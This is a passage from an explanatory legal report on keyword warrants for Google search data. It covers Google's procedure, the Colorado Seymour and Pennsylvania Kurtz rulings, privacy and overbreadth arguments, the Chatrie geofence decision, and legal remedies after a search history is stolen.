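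The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains how Google responds to a warrant for a search term. Google staff write a query that matches the warrant and run it against billions of records from Search and Maps. The query can also return longer searches that contain the term, such as "condos at 123 Main Street" when the warrant is for "123 Main Street". Google removes the account identifiers and gives police a file with each search's text, time, approximate location and results. Police then choose the relevant entries and ask Google to identify the users, which sometimes requires a second warrant.

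Google also gives police the searches people make while signed out, which it links to IP addresses, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

Keyword warrants can work because very few people search for any one private address. Julia Skinner, a Pennsylvania prosecutor, says in WHYY's *Police are finding suspects based on their online searches* that the method works best when the crime was planned and the name or address is distinctive. Police have also used broader terms, such as "pipe bomb", when they sought people's searches after a series of bombings in Austin, Texas.

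### An arson in Denver and a rape near Milton

In 2020 a fire killed five people in a Denver house. Two months later police still had no suspects, according to a court opinion published on the legal database Leagle. They obtained a warrant for records of Google searches for the address over about two weeks before the fire. Google found 61 searches by eight accounts, and the results helped police identify three teenagers, including Gavin Seymour.

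According to Colorado Lawyer's summary, *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's Supreme Court held that the state constitution protects the privacy of a person's Google search history. Seymour argued that the warrant was far too broad because Google had to search its entire database. The majority disagreed, reasoning that filtering by address and date made the search much less intrusive.

The harder question was probable cause, which means a fair probability that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. Police had no particular reason to suspect any of the people whose searches Google examined. The majority treated the warrant as lacking probable cause but let prosecutors use the evidence under the good-faith exception, which applies when police reasonably rely on a warrant that later proves invalid. Justice Berkenkotter accepted that result but agreed with the two dissenters that the search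 was unconstitutional. "Certainly, there was no probable cause as to Seymour," she wrote, as quoted in Law Week Colorado's *Colorado Supreme Court Affirms 'Reverse-Keyword' Warrant in People v. Seymour*.

The Pennsylvania case began in July 2016, when a man abducted a woman from her home in a remote development near Milton while her husband was working a night shift. He raped her and left her less than a mile from the house. Police got a warrant for Google's records of searches for her name or address during the week of the attack. More than a year later, Google reported that someone had searched for the address twice from one IP address a few hours before the crime.

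The IP address led police to John Kurtz, a prison guard. They collected a cigarette butt he had thrown away, and its DNA matched DNA from the victim. Kurtz confessed to this rape and to attacks on four other women.

Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld his conviction in December 2025, but no majority of its seven justices agreed on the reason. Justice Wecht wrote in the lead opinion, which had three votes, that people can't reasonably expect ordinary Google searches to stay private, because they choose to send their words to Google and could use a library or a telephone instead. Fisher Phillips' *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Holds No Reasonable Expectation of Privacy in Internet Search* presents this as the court's holding, although it lacked a majority. It also notes that the opinion covers only "general, unprotected internet use", so the opinion may not apply to someone who takes steps to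 hide their searches.

In her concurrence in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), Chief Justice Todd did not decide the privacy question, because state law appeared to require a warrant and police had one. She found probable cause because the remote location, the husband's absence, police experience with similar offenders and the widespread use of Google made it reasonably likely that the attacker had looked up the victim or her address.

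| Question | Colorado, 2023 | Pennsylvania, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the constitution protect the privacy of Google searches? | All seven judges found some protection | Three said no, one said yes, and three relied on probable cause instead |
| Did police have probable cause? | Three said no, and four treated the warrant as defective without settling the question | Three said yes, one said no, and three relied on the lack of privacy instead |
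| Could prosecutors use the evidence? | Five said yes, two said no | Six said yes, one said no |

The police affidavit in the Pennsylvania case said the attacker was probably very familiar with the victim and had probably followed her home. This weakens the argument for the warrant, because such an attacker would already have known where she lived and had less need to search for her address. Kurtz's lawyer called the request a guess, though he conceded that "It was a good guess." The request's success can't make the warrant valid, because judges have to assess probable cause from what police wrote in the affidavit before the search.

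### The arguments for and against

Keyword warrants can solve serious crimes when police have no other leads. In the Kurtz case, one helped stop a man who had attacked five women. Prosecutors' groups stressed that the warrant covered only one week of searches for the victim's name and address. Police do not receive anyone's full search history at the first stage, so keyword warrants are much less intrusive than the profiling described in earlier sections.

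Critics object that Google has to search everyone's records to produce even a short list. In a brief for the EFF and two associations of defence lawyers in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, Mishkin, Crocker and Lynch (2024) compare keyword warrants with the general warrants that, before the American Revolution, let British officials search without naming a suspect or place. They argue that police should need probable cause for every user whose data Google searches. That standard would rule out nearly all keyword warrants, because police use them when they don't know whom to suspect.

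Innocent people can also end up on the list. Google returned 57 searches in the Kurtz case, many of them from emergency workers trying to find the house after the attack. If only the two searches from Kurtz's IP address were relevant, the list's precision was about 4%. Police could set aside searches made after the crime, but other matches are harder to dismiss. For example, the Denver warrant was for an address on Truckee Street, and the EFF points out that several Colorado towns and four other states have streets with that name.

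Limiting a request to a distinctive address and a short period reduces this problem but does not remove it. If police request searches for a phrase like "pipe bomb", they could receive those of students, novelists and people who had just watched the news. People who know this may also avoid searching for legitimate information about crime or politics.

### Google's own challenges

Google has contested some of these warrants in court. Someone planted pipe bombs near the Democratic and Republican party headquarters in Washington on the evening before the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. In 2023 the Justice Department demanded the identities of hundreds of people who had earlier searched for the two buildings. Google had complied with earlier warrants in the inquiry but called this one "grossly overbroad", according to *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed*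 (2026), Bloomberg Law's June report on the newly unsealed records.

Google argued that the warrant would expose innocent people to government scrutiny over politically oriented searches. The objection is more convincing here than in the case of the house near Milton, because many people had ordinary reasons to look up a party's headquarters after a bitter election.

Google is also fighting a request from Las Vegas police, who are looking for a lead in a homicide case and want data on people who searched for certain keywords. Aldrete (2026) reported the challenge in October in *Google challenges Las Vegas police's warrant as an "illegal general warrant"*. Google does not publish how many keyword warrants it receives, so it isn't clear how often it objects.

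### What the Chatrie ruling may mean for queries

The most important recent precedent is about location data. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police used a geofence warrant, which is a warrant for a company's records of which phones were in a certain area at a certain time. Google first gave them anonymous records for 19 users within 150 metres of the building. Police narrowed these to nine and then to three, and Google identified those three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

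In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that police conduct a search when they get such data from Google. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches therefore applies, and police normally need a valid warrant. The court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in this case was valid.

The government relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as their bank. It argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location history. Justice Kagan replied in the majority opinion that phone users don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

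That reply also weakens Justice Wecht's argument in *Kurtz*, which came six months earlier and depended on people's choice to use Google. Kagan compared location history to a personal journal that people can consult and edit, and Google's My Activity page similarly lets people look through and delete their searches. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the ruling casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information.

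But the Supreme Court ruled only on location data. In his dissent, Justice Alito wrote that a person's Google search history still falls "squarely within" the third-party doctrine, though he feared the majority's reasoning would eventually extend to it. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, would protect location history as the user's property. He cited *Seymour*, in which the Colorado court held that copying a search history interferes with its owner's rights.

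Even if *Chatrie* does cover queries, keyword warrants could continue, because police in Colorado and Pennsylvania already had warrants. Courts have not settled whether any warrant can justify searching everyone's records. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that geofence warrants cannot, because Google had to look through 592 million accounts to find a few phones. The same reasoning would seem to forbid keyword warrants, but the Colorado court rejected a similar argument. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that the Supreme Court gave no sign of which view it would take.

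Google has ended geofence searches of users' location history by moving the data to their devices. It can't as easily move search queries off its servers, which have to process them to find results. Legislatures can act sooner than the courts, and Utah already restricts keyword warrants.

Police may also avoid the warrant requirement by buying data. *Chatrie* did not address purchases from data brokers, and Just Security warns that the Fourth Amendment may not cover them. An agency that bought records like Jumpshot's could search them for an address without asking a judge.

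### Legal protection after a theft

Stealing a search history is a crime, and so is using one for fraud or blackmail. The GDPR also applies to a thief who profiles victims for profit, but regulators can't enforce it against someone they can't identify.

The GDPR is more useful against legitimate companies. A lender or advertiser in the EU that buys a stolen history still needs a legal ground to process it, and an exception under Article 9 for any sensitive data. The victim can ask the company for a copy of the data and have it deleted. These rules reduce the number of buyers, but they help only if the victim or a regulator discovers the purchase.

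Victims' legal protection also depends on where the thief got the history. If hackers take it from a company's servers, the company must generally tell the regulator within 72 hours of finding out, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Victims can claim compensation for damage if the company broke the GDPR. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that even the fear of misuse can count as damage. If an infostealer copies the history from someone's own laptop, there may be no company to notify the victim or pay compensation.

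American states have laws on data breaches too, but most cover only listed items, such as a name together with a Social Security number or bank details, so they may not cover a stolen list of searches. The Avast order applies only to Avast and doesn't bind a criminal who steals the same kind of data.

The Fourth Amendment offers even less protection against theft by private individuals, because it limits only the government. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen, since the government had played no part in the theft. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), officers without a warrant may generally examine only what the private person had already examined. If a thief has read a victim's searches and hands them to police, officers may therefore be able to read them without a warrant, even if they would have needed one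 to get the same searches from Google.
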